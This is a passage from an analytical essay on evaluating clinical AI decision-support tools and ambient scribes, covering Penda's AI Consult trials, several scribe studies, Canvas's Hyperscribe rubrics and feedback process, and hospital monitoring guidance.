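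From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who didn't. The paper's headline total is 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several authors work for OpenAI or Penda.

A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They judged the clinicians' work, not the tool's advice, and didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table shows how much less common errors were in the AI group, with 95% confidence intervals.

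| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3%) |

From March onward, AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29), but their disagreement should have affected both groups similarly.

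A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the written record. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their median note was 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who had always given good advice but now wrote it down would appear to have improved. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a language model had also been checking the clinicians' notes as they wrote them.

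The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, extra time that no rating of the advice would include. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Visits left in red

Penda's managers tracked the share of visits "left in red" to see whether clinicians were acting on the most serious warnings. A visit is left in red if AI Consult's final response in any category was red. For example, a clinician might prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic and get a red alert. If they remove the drug, AI Consult checks the record again and will probably return green or yellow. If they acknowledge the alert but change nothing, the visit is left in red.

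AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so Penda could see how many of their visits would have ended with a red alert. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, which meant the alerts were barely changing what clinicians did. Penda reviewed the alerts and found that most were sound.

The rate alone couldn't show whether clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them or rejected them. To find out, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and asked for their views in surveys and online discussions.

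Some alerts arrived too late. When many clinicians used the system at once, responses were much slower than in testing, and Penda had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Alerts also came late when clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had moved on, so a drug warning could appear when the patient already had the drug. Penda coached these clinicians to document during the visit, which was a major change for some.

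During the first month, an infant in the AI group came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and later died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. A grader would probably have given those alerts full marks, but Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts didn't appear reliably at that stage and the system wasn't yet recording acknowledgements.

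Clinicians sometimes had good reasons to reject an alert. One complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Zero unresolved red alerts would therefore be a poor target, since clinicians could reach it by following bad advice or by adding words to the note until the color changed.

To persuade clinicians to take well-founded alerts seriously, Penda appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others and discussed real cases in training sessions. It also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The clinicians with the lowest rates reached zero, but those with the highest rates got worse again toward the end. Korom and colleagues suspect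 these clinicians had lost interest in the tool.

The physicians' ratings partly support the measure. The physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the final treatment color was red, 54.0% where it was yellow and 33.6% where it was green. The pattern was similar for diagnosis and history, but for tests the final color had no clear relationship with errors.

Clinicians' ratings of AI Consult would have given Penda little reason to worry. Clinicians rated 12.5% of its responses, a much larger share than in most such systems, and 94.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up.

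It's harder to say which of Penda's changes helped. Three of the four error reductions were larger after the first month, but the confidence intervals overlap. Penda had made the software faster, revised the prompts and started coaching within a few weeks, and it didn't randomize any of these changes. Coaching may have produced most of any improvement, or it may have had no effect until the alerts arrived on time.

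### The later trial in Kenya

A larger test of whether AI Consult helps patients began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

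Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 8.6% of the control group's.

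In the trial, expert reviewers examined 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note when the clinician had AI Consult. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was unjustified 71.6% of the time.

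The advice was usually good, but clinicians often didn't take all of it, much as in the first study. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to measure its effect in routine care. More coaching might have produced a larger benefit, but the trial can't show this. It was also designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software when most patients recover anyway. Some clinicians in the control group had presumably just spent 11 weeks using AI Consult. If they remembered what they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

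### Eighteen pairs of notes on the Gold Coast

Researchers at Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service in Australia collected note scores and users' reports for the same ambient scribe. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* covers 100 outpatient clinicians who had access to the scribe for 16 weeks. The study had no randomized control group.

Before the launch, the scribe ran silently in five clinics while doctors wrote their notes as usual. A senior clinician on the project team then scored 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments, using a version of the PDQI-9 questionnaire with a maximum score of 40. The AI notes averaged 37.06 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The scribe did best on organization and thoroughness, but its notes scored slightly lower than the clinicians' for accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 compared with 4.83.

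The difference of about 2.5 points is weak evidence because it comes from one rater and 18 pairs of notes. The paper doesn't report whether the rater knew which note was which, and the rater, as a member of the team introducing the scribe, might have hoped it would do well.

The paper concludes that its different kinds of data agreed with each other, which is true for general note quality. Of the 43 clinicians who answered the survey, 88% thought the scribe produced a good note and 84% said it made them more efficient.

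The results agree less well on invented content. The AI notes averaged 4.83 out of 5 for being free of it, but 47% of the survey respondents had seen the scribe make something up, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings. Both results could be right, because if one note in 50 contained an invention, a sample of 18 would probably include none, while a clinician who used the scribe twice a week for 16 weeks would have about an even chance of seeing at least one. The survey is therefore better for detecting the problem, though neither figure shows how often it occurs.

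The note scores were also a poor predictor of how often clinicians used the scribe. The median clinician used it in two consultations a week, and the ten participants in orthopedics averaged only seven consultations each over the whole trial. Junior doctors usually write the notes in that department and prefer them short, so the thoroughness that raised the scribe's scores may have made it less attractive there. Another clinician tried to build a suitable template but, with patients waiting, "didn't have time to sit and tinker".

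The trial's 58% acceptance figure measures how much wording 21 drafts shared with the final notes, not how many notes clinicians accepted unchanged.

### What the randomized scribe trials measured

Randomized trials of ambient scribes have mostly measured how much time clinicians spend on notes and how exhausted they feel. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, includes 13 studies of scribes that measured workload or burnout, and describes two randomized trials as the best of them. Two trials from American health systems are examples of this research.

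*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the results of a two-month study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which researchers assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or their usual way of working. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial in Wisconsin, where 66 clinicians started using Abridge in three randomly chosen waves, six weeks apart. Those still waiting served as the comparison group.

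| Measure | Los Angeles | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Time on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day |
| Exhaustion or burnout | Lower with DAX, probably lower with Nabla | Lower |
| Note content | Survey questions about inaccuracies | Model-graded quality, and a check of diagnosis codes |
| Problems using the tool | Survey questions about usability | Interviews, and monitoring of use and time |

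Physicians in the Los Angeles trial used the scribes in only about a third of visits, but the trial compared all physicians' time across all visits, including those without a scribe. That comparison is the right one for a hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe. If all the time Nabla saved came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, the saving in those visits would be roughly 32%. A study limited to those visits might report a much larger effect than the hospital would get.

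DAX users reported a clear drop in mental load, even though the trial found no clear time savings. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. A separate, non-randomized study covered more than 1,800 scribe users. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote it, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. Clinicians may value being able to look at the patient, or worry less about forgetting something. A hospital that judged a scribe only by minutes saved could therefore reject one that its doctors find useful.

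Both trials included some assessment of the notes. Physicians in Los Angeles reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" on a five-point scale. The Wisconsin team had a language model grade 7,966 notes, and the averages were mostly close to the maximum of 5, including 4.83 for usefulness and 4.99 for comprehensibility. Afshar and Baumann do not compare these averages with scores for notes that clinicians wrote themselves, so the averages add little to the case for the scribe. In the check of diagnosis codes against professional coders' decisions, however, the scribe's notes scored 6.87 out of 10 for compliance, compared with 5.94 for clinicians' own notes.

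### Why a trial rarely finds the fault

Before the Wisconsin trial began, 20 clinicians tried the scribe, and their notes supported fewer of the diagnosis codes, the standard labels that hospitals use for billing. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues report in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* that the share of codes with supporting evidence in the note fell from 79% to 35%.

The drop in accuracy came from a change in the note template. The hospital's old template had automatically displayed any diagnosis the doctor entered elsewhere in the EHR, for example when ordering a test, which reminded the doctor to write down the evidence for it. With the scribe, those diagnoses no longer appeared in the note. Accuracy returned to its earlier level after a new template restored them.

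A rubric based on the conversation could easily have missed this, because a note can accurately reflect everything said in the room and still not support a code that the doctor entered with an order. The usual trial outcomes might have missed it too, since the team found no significant change in time in notes or after-hours work between the two weeks before the new template and the two weeks after. The coders found the problem by reading the notes from 797 visits alongside the codes. Their reviews during this phase took 598 hours.

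A randomized trial can show whether a scribe saves time, even if nobody complains and every note scores well. Randomization makes it unlikely that a difference arose because keener doctors chose the scribe or the clinic had a quiet month. But the trial tests the whole product, including its text, buttons, templates, training and connection to the EHR. The Los Angeles results therefore can't show whether Nabla saved time through better drafts or fewer clicks. They also can't show whether Nabla is faster than DAX, because the two confidence intervals overlap.

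Averages can also hide a fault that infuriates users when it happens. If a scribe loses one recording in 50, and each loss takes up five minutes of the doctor's time, a doctor with 20 visits a day would lose an average of two minutes a day. The Wisconsin estimate of time saved ran from 15 to 26 minutes a day, so a two-minute loss would fall within the uncertainty, and the scribe would still save far more time than it wasted.

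Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor can also update a scribe without warning during the trial, so the version in week 15 may not work like the one in week 2. They checked for sudden changes in use and documentation time over rolling two-week periods, and any significant change led to an investigation of its cause.

To measure the effect of one feature, researchers would have to randomize that feature and keep the rest of the product the same. Canvas could have given half of Hyperscribe's users the new Play, Pause and Stop icons a month before the others, then compared how long each group took to finish a recording. Such a trial would probably be cheaper than one of the whole scribe, because a delay in stopping a recording can be measured within seconds, while burnout takes weeks to change.

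## Combining rubric checks with user feedback and monitoring

According to Shah and colleagues, Canvas uses rubric scores alongside users' comments, technical records and running costs to identify possible changes to Hyperscribe. Engineers test each change on the 823 stored cases before release. Canvas then uses comments and records from the new version to identify further changes.

Rubric scores compare versions of the system by the same criteria, user comments describe experiences in live use, and technical monitoring tracks speed and reliability. Cost tracking shows whether Canvas can afford to keep running the system.

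### The test before release

Testing a version costs about $3,600, or roughly 44 cents per note, and should catch a large drop in quality. If a new prompt made the scribe ignore medications, for example, scores would fall in many cases. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a change made one note in 100 lose 50 points, the average would fall by half a point and the median would hardly move. Median scores for Hyperscribe's first four versions differed by up to 0.7 points, so a change of half a point wouldn't stand out. Engineers could catch more of these faults by also reading the notes whose scores fell the most.

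Shah and colleagues don't give a pass mark for release, and a strict one could block changes that users want. Every rubric rewards completeness, but some users complained that their notes were almost transcripts, so shortening the notes could please those users and still lower the score. Canvas partly avoided this conflict by letting users customize the level of detail, but the seven published tests don't cover each practice's own settings.

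### Plans that were too short

A clinician's comment drew attention to single-sentence plans. In response, Canvas changed how Hyperscribe finds instructions in the transcript, reorganized the structured data and improved the prompts. It also let users customize individual commands and explained some configuration settings to customers.

Rubrics can help confirm this repair if their criteria are specific. A one-sentence plan could satisfy "Reward for including a treatment plan", but probably not "Reward for recording the new dose, the blood test and the follow-up in two weeks". Good criteria for plans are hard to write, though, as the rubric authors told Shah and colleagues.

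Running the visits that led to the complaints through both the old and new versions would be a more convincing check. The clinicians who complained could then compare the plans without knowing which version produced each one.

### A father's illness in the patient's record

A comment also revealed that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's. Engineers used the technical records to trace the error to vague wording in the prompt that turns the transcript into instructions. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish between patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech-to-text service that was better at recognizing speakers.

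The benchmark can test only the new prompt. Its cases start from stored transcripts that already have speaker labels, so replacing the speech-to-text service doesn't change the scores. To test the service, Canvas would have to run recorded visits through the old and new versions and count the wrong labels.

Comments about misattribution became rarer after the changes, but there were too few to show that the repair worked. A direct test would need a fair number of visits. If the old version made this mistake in one visit in 50, a new version that was no better would still have a 36% chance of making no such mistake in 50 test visits, and about a 5% chance of making none in 150. Using visits in which patients discuss a relative's illness would reduce the number needed, since the mistake should be more common in them.

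### A recording that users couldn't stop

Canvas also learned of the fault in the pause control from a comment, and redesigned the controls. The redesign isn't among the seven versions in the published benchmark results. Running the benchmark on it could show only that the notes hadn't got worse.

Shah and colleagues write in their conclusion that the fixes prompted by feedback were "validated through controlled experimentation before release". The benchmark can't have provided that validation for the controls.

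A usability tester could confirm the repair in minutes by starting a recording, pausing it and pressing Stop. If the recording stops, the original fault is gone. An automated script could repeat the check before every release.

Finding out whether the new controls are easier to use would take longer. Canvas could count how often users press Resume and then Stop in quick succession, which should become rare. It could also count recordings that users stop and immediately replace with new ones, which might point to accidental presses. Further comments might reveal other problems, but a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the controls are good. Shah and colleagues describe no usability test or session measure for the new design.

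### Complaints fell while the score stayed the same

The rubric scores and users' comments seem to conflict on the repair of short plans. Shah and colleagues credit the new data structure and the new way of finding instructions with ending the complaints. But the median score stayed near 84% in the two benchmark versions that seem to match these changes, and rose only with newer language models.

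Both results could be right. If the plan criterion has a weight of 2 out of 10, a fuller plan that raises the criterion's satisfaction value from 0.5 to 1 adds 10 points to the note's score. But if this happens in only a minority of cases, the median may not move. The new way of finding instructions raised the lower quartile, so some of the weaker notes may have improved. Only 12.5% of the cases were long encounters, where a one-sentence plan is least likely to be adequate.

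The complaints could also have stopped for reasons the benchmark doesn't cover. Some users may have fixed their plans by customizing the commands, and others may have stopped commenting.

Newer models could explain both the higher scores and the drop in complaints. The comments ran from September to December 2025, and the release with the engineering changes came out in November. Shah and colleagues say that the live system uses Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, but they don't say which models it used before and after that release, or when they ran the benchmark tests. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so Canvas must have adopted it after the first comments came in. If Canvas adopted it in the November release, the timing can't show whether the model or the engineering made the plans longer.

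So the timing shows only that complaints about plans nearly stopped after a release that included work on plans. One more benchmark run, costing about $3,600, could help explain the scores. Canvas would need to test the newer models without the engineering changes and score the criteria for plans separately. If each version built on the one before, it has already tested the older models with and without those changes, and the newer models with them.

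### Which evidence finds which fault

The table below compares four sources of evidence on faults in Hyperscribe and other scribes. The entries are judgements about what each source can usually detect.

| Fault | Rubric scores on stored cases | Users' comments | Automatic records | Watching people use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note omits something in the transcript | Good if a criterion names it | Only if the clinician notices | Poor | Possible if someone checks the note |
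| Relative's illness recorded as the patient's | Partial, because speaker labels are already fixed | Only if the clinician notices | Useful for tracing the cause | Good if the test visit includes a relative's illness |
| Plan too short | Weak if the criteria are vague | Good | Weak, though software could count words | Good if clinicians read the plan |
| Paused recording can't be stopped | None | Good | Good if the log includes button presses | Good if someone tries to stop while paused |
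| Recording lost | None | Good if the app accepts comments without a note | Good if the log includes every start | Good only if it happens during the test |
| Recording stopped too early | None if the rubric comes from the short transcript | Only if the clinician notices | Weak | Good |
| Draft arrives late | None | Good for long delays | Good | Good for judging whether the delay matters |
| Note has to be copied by hand | None | Good | Often missing, because copying happens outside the tool | Good |
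| Clinician stops using the scribe | None | Poor | Good at showing that it happened, poor at showing why | Poor, unless researchers seek out former users |

Canvas's process could find most of these faults, but it depends heavily on comments to identify problems with the controls. A developer could reduce this dependence by adding a few other kinds of evidence.

### Counting failed sessions

Evaluators can also count how every attempted session ends, since grading only finished notes misses sessions that produced no note. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small pilot in palliative medicine, two resident doctors tried to use a scribe 22 times. They abandoned one attempt for hygiene reasons, and the scribe failed for technical reasons in two others, leaving 19 notes to grade.

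In two of the 19 cases, the residents gave up editing because the draft needed more than an hour of work. Each was that resident's first successful transcription. The comparison of documentation time therefore covered only the other 17 cases and left out what may have been the two slowest. Anyone who saw only the average editing time would underestimate the editing a new user faces.

The pilot had too few sessions to show how often the scribe fails. Two failures in 21 sessions are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 30%. A large clinic could get a much better estimate within a week if its software recorded every start and its outcome.

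The most useful figures would probably be the shares of started sessions in which the user signs a note, abandons the session, or restarts it for the same patient within a few minutes. Some abandoned sessions will be harmless, for example if a patient withdraws consent, so someone should ask users about a sample of them. Penda's "left in red" rate similarly prompted managers to find out why clinicians weren't acting on alerts.

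### Reviewing individual failures

Counts are less useful for rare but serious events. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss cases that went badly and what to change. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar meetings for AI tools. Mui also coordinated the clinicians who wrote Canvas's rubrics.

Under the proposal, a clinician who notices an error or near miss fills in a short form recording the tool's input, its output and what a safe output would have been. Investigators try to preserve the logs, model version and interface details. A panel then reviews the case without assigning blame and makes a named person responsible for correcting the problem, with a deadline and a follow-up plan.

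The panel classifies each case by its trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action. In one example, a new patient should take methotrexate weekly for her arthritis, but her records omit the frequency and her pill bottle is labeled for daily use (the trigger). The model relies on the label (the mechanism) and recommends a daily refill, which could cause severe poisoning (the clinical pathway). The corrective actions include an automatic check of the drug's frequency and a pharmacist's review.

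The same scheme could be useful for a scribe. Suppose the note from the stomach-pain visit lacks the penicillin allergy because someone pressed Stop early. The trigger is the early Stop, the mechanism is that Hyperscribe can't resume the recording, and the clinical pathway is a chart without the allergy. The corrective action might be to add a way to resume recording.

Little evidence so far shows how well the method works. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five cases, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. The cases were language models' responses to written scenarios, and all five involved bad or incomplete advice about medication. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the method prospectively and that reviewers will see only the events clinicians recognize as related to AI.

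Vendors may also be unable or unwilling to supply the logs. The proposal treats missing logs as a weakness the institution should address. Addressing it would have helped at Penda, where staff couldn't tell whether a clinician had seen the red alerts for an infant who later died. But the reviews cover harm and near-misses, so an awkward pause button would rarely qualify for one.

### Turning comments into tests

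Developers can also use comments to improve the rubrics. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model read reviewers' comments on particular passages and write criteria that would explain the comments. The model then used the criteria to predict comments, compared its predictions with the real ones and revised the criteria.

A model scored the predictions from 0 to 10 on text held back for testing. Across nine tasks, the average was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the criteria and 4.93 after the full process, so most of the improvement came from the first draft. On medical chats, the full process scored 7.31, only slightly higher than the 7.08 from showing the model similar past comments.

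The medical chats and comments were built from HealthBench, so they aren't evidence about real clinicians' feedback. The model was also given the passage each reviewer had commented on, whereas a grader checking a new visit note would have to find the faulty passage itself.

This method could turn the complaint about the father's illness into a criterion for visits that involve relatives. It can't help with the complaint about paused recordings, which isn't about any passage of text. The script that presses Pause and then Stop can test the controls, and a time limit can test for slow drafts. Canvas would make better use of its comments by turning each one into a test of the part of the product that failed.

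### Asking people who don't comment

All of these methods miss users who never report anything. Unell and colleagues cite research in which acceptance of clinical decision support varied with users' professions and specialties, and with how closely the tool fitted existing workflows. A sample of these silent users should therefore include different roles and departments, as well as people who tried the scribe and stopped.

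The sample can be small if the aim is to discover problems. Suppose one in ten former users stopped because of a particular fault. If a clinic calls 30 former users at random and they all answer frankly, there is a 96% chance that at least one will mention it. Thirty calls could therefore reveal a problem that hadn't come up in months of comments from enthusiasts, though they wouldn't give a precise estimate of how common it is.

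### Current monitoring guidance

Official and professional bodies now recommend several kinds of monitoring. NHS England tells health organizations to audit notes, review incident reports and monitor how much staff use the AI scribe. It also asks them to collect and analyze data independently of the manufacturer, and to compare reported performance with what they observe. For example, a clinic could check whether the completion rate a vendor reports from stored transcripts is as high with live recordings.

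NHS England gives 99.9% availability as an example target for a supplier contract, which would allow about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A scribe with no way to stop a paused recording could still meet that target, so a contract also needs measures of how well people can use the product.

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommend in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. They call for more frequent checks of tools that influence clinical decisions, while documentation tools "can be checked periodically". They also recommend channels through which vendors can tell hospitals about updates that might require an extra check.

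Periodic checks may not be frequent enough for an AI scribe. Although a scribe only writes notes, a false psychiatric history it adds to a patient's chart could influence treatment long after the visit.

The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification that covers monitoring. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the program certifies organizations and does not validate individual AI products. A certified hospital could therefore still have an AI scribe with bad controls, though it should be better prepared to discover them.

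*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends setting safety thresholds before launch and planning how staff will work if the hospital has to switch a tool off. It also notes that many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, so a hospital may have to do much of the checking itself.

In a useful arrangement described at Duke Health, staff can flag AI involvement in an ordinary patient safety report, and a separate repository holds concerns about usability and workflow. Staff can therefore report a problem with a pause button even if it put nobody at risk. Someone still has to watch for complaints that belong in both places, because a workflow problem such as a lost recording can endanger the patient in some visits.

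The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* recommends tracking technical performance, patients' outcomes and how clinicians use the tool, including friction that leads to workarounds. The AMA's *Your organization has rolled out the health AI tool. What's next?* describes a toolkit that also includes checks of output quality and user satisfaction. These recommendations fit the evidence from scribes well, but they leave each organization to decide which session failures to count.

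### Cost, volunteers and the lack of a comparison

Combining so many sources is expensive. Canvas's rubrics alone took about $92,000 worth of clinicians' time. IHI acknowledges that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring, and that methods for monitoring generative AI are still developing.

However, a clinic doesn't have to do all of this itself. The vendor can pay for the rubrics once and reuse them for every version, until the notes become so good that rubric scores no longer distinguish them. The clinic can count failed sessions, call some users who haven't given feedback, and review the few serious incidents. Joyce and colleagues suggest that simple feedback tools and periodic reviews may be enough for lower-risk products.

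Volunteer bias is another concern. Shah and colleagues reply that the comments don't need to cover every failure for the process to work. That is a good defence of using comments to find faults, but a much weaker defence of treating the falling share of error reports as evidence that the product improved.

Finally, Canvas had no comparison group of practices that used Hyperscribe without this process. Users may have become happier because the language models improved, because users learned to avoid the faults, or because unhappy users left. Showing that a simple fault was fixed doesn't require a comparison group. If users couldn't stop a paused recording before the redesign and now can, the redesign fixed that fault.

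Testing the larger claim that the whole process improves the product does require a comparison. Canvas could release non-urgent fixes to practices in random order, as suggested earlier for the new icons, and compare failed sessions and users' ratings between practices that have the fixes and those still waiting. It should release safety fixes to everyone at once, so the comparison would provide the least evidence about the most serious faults.
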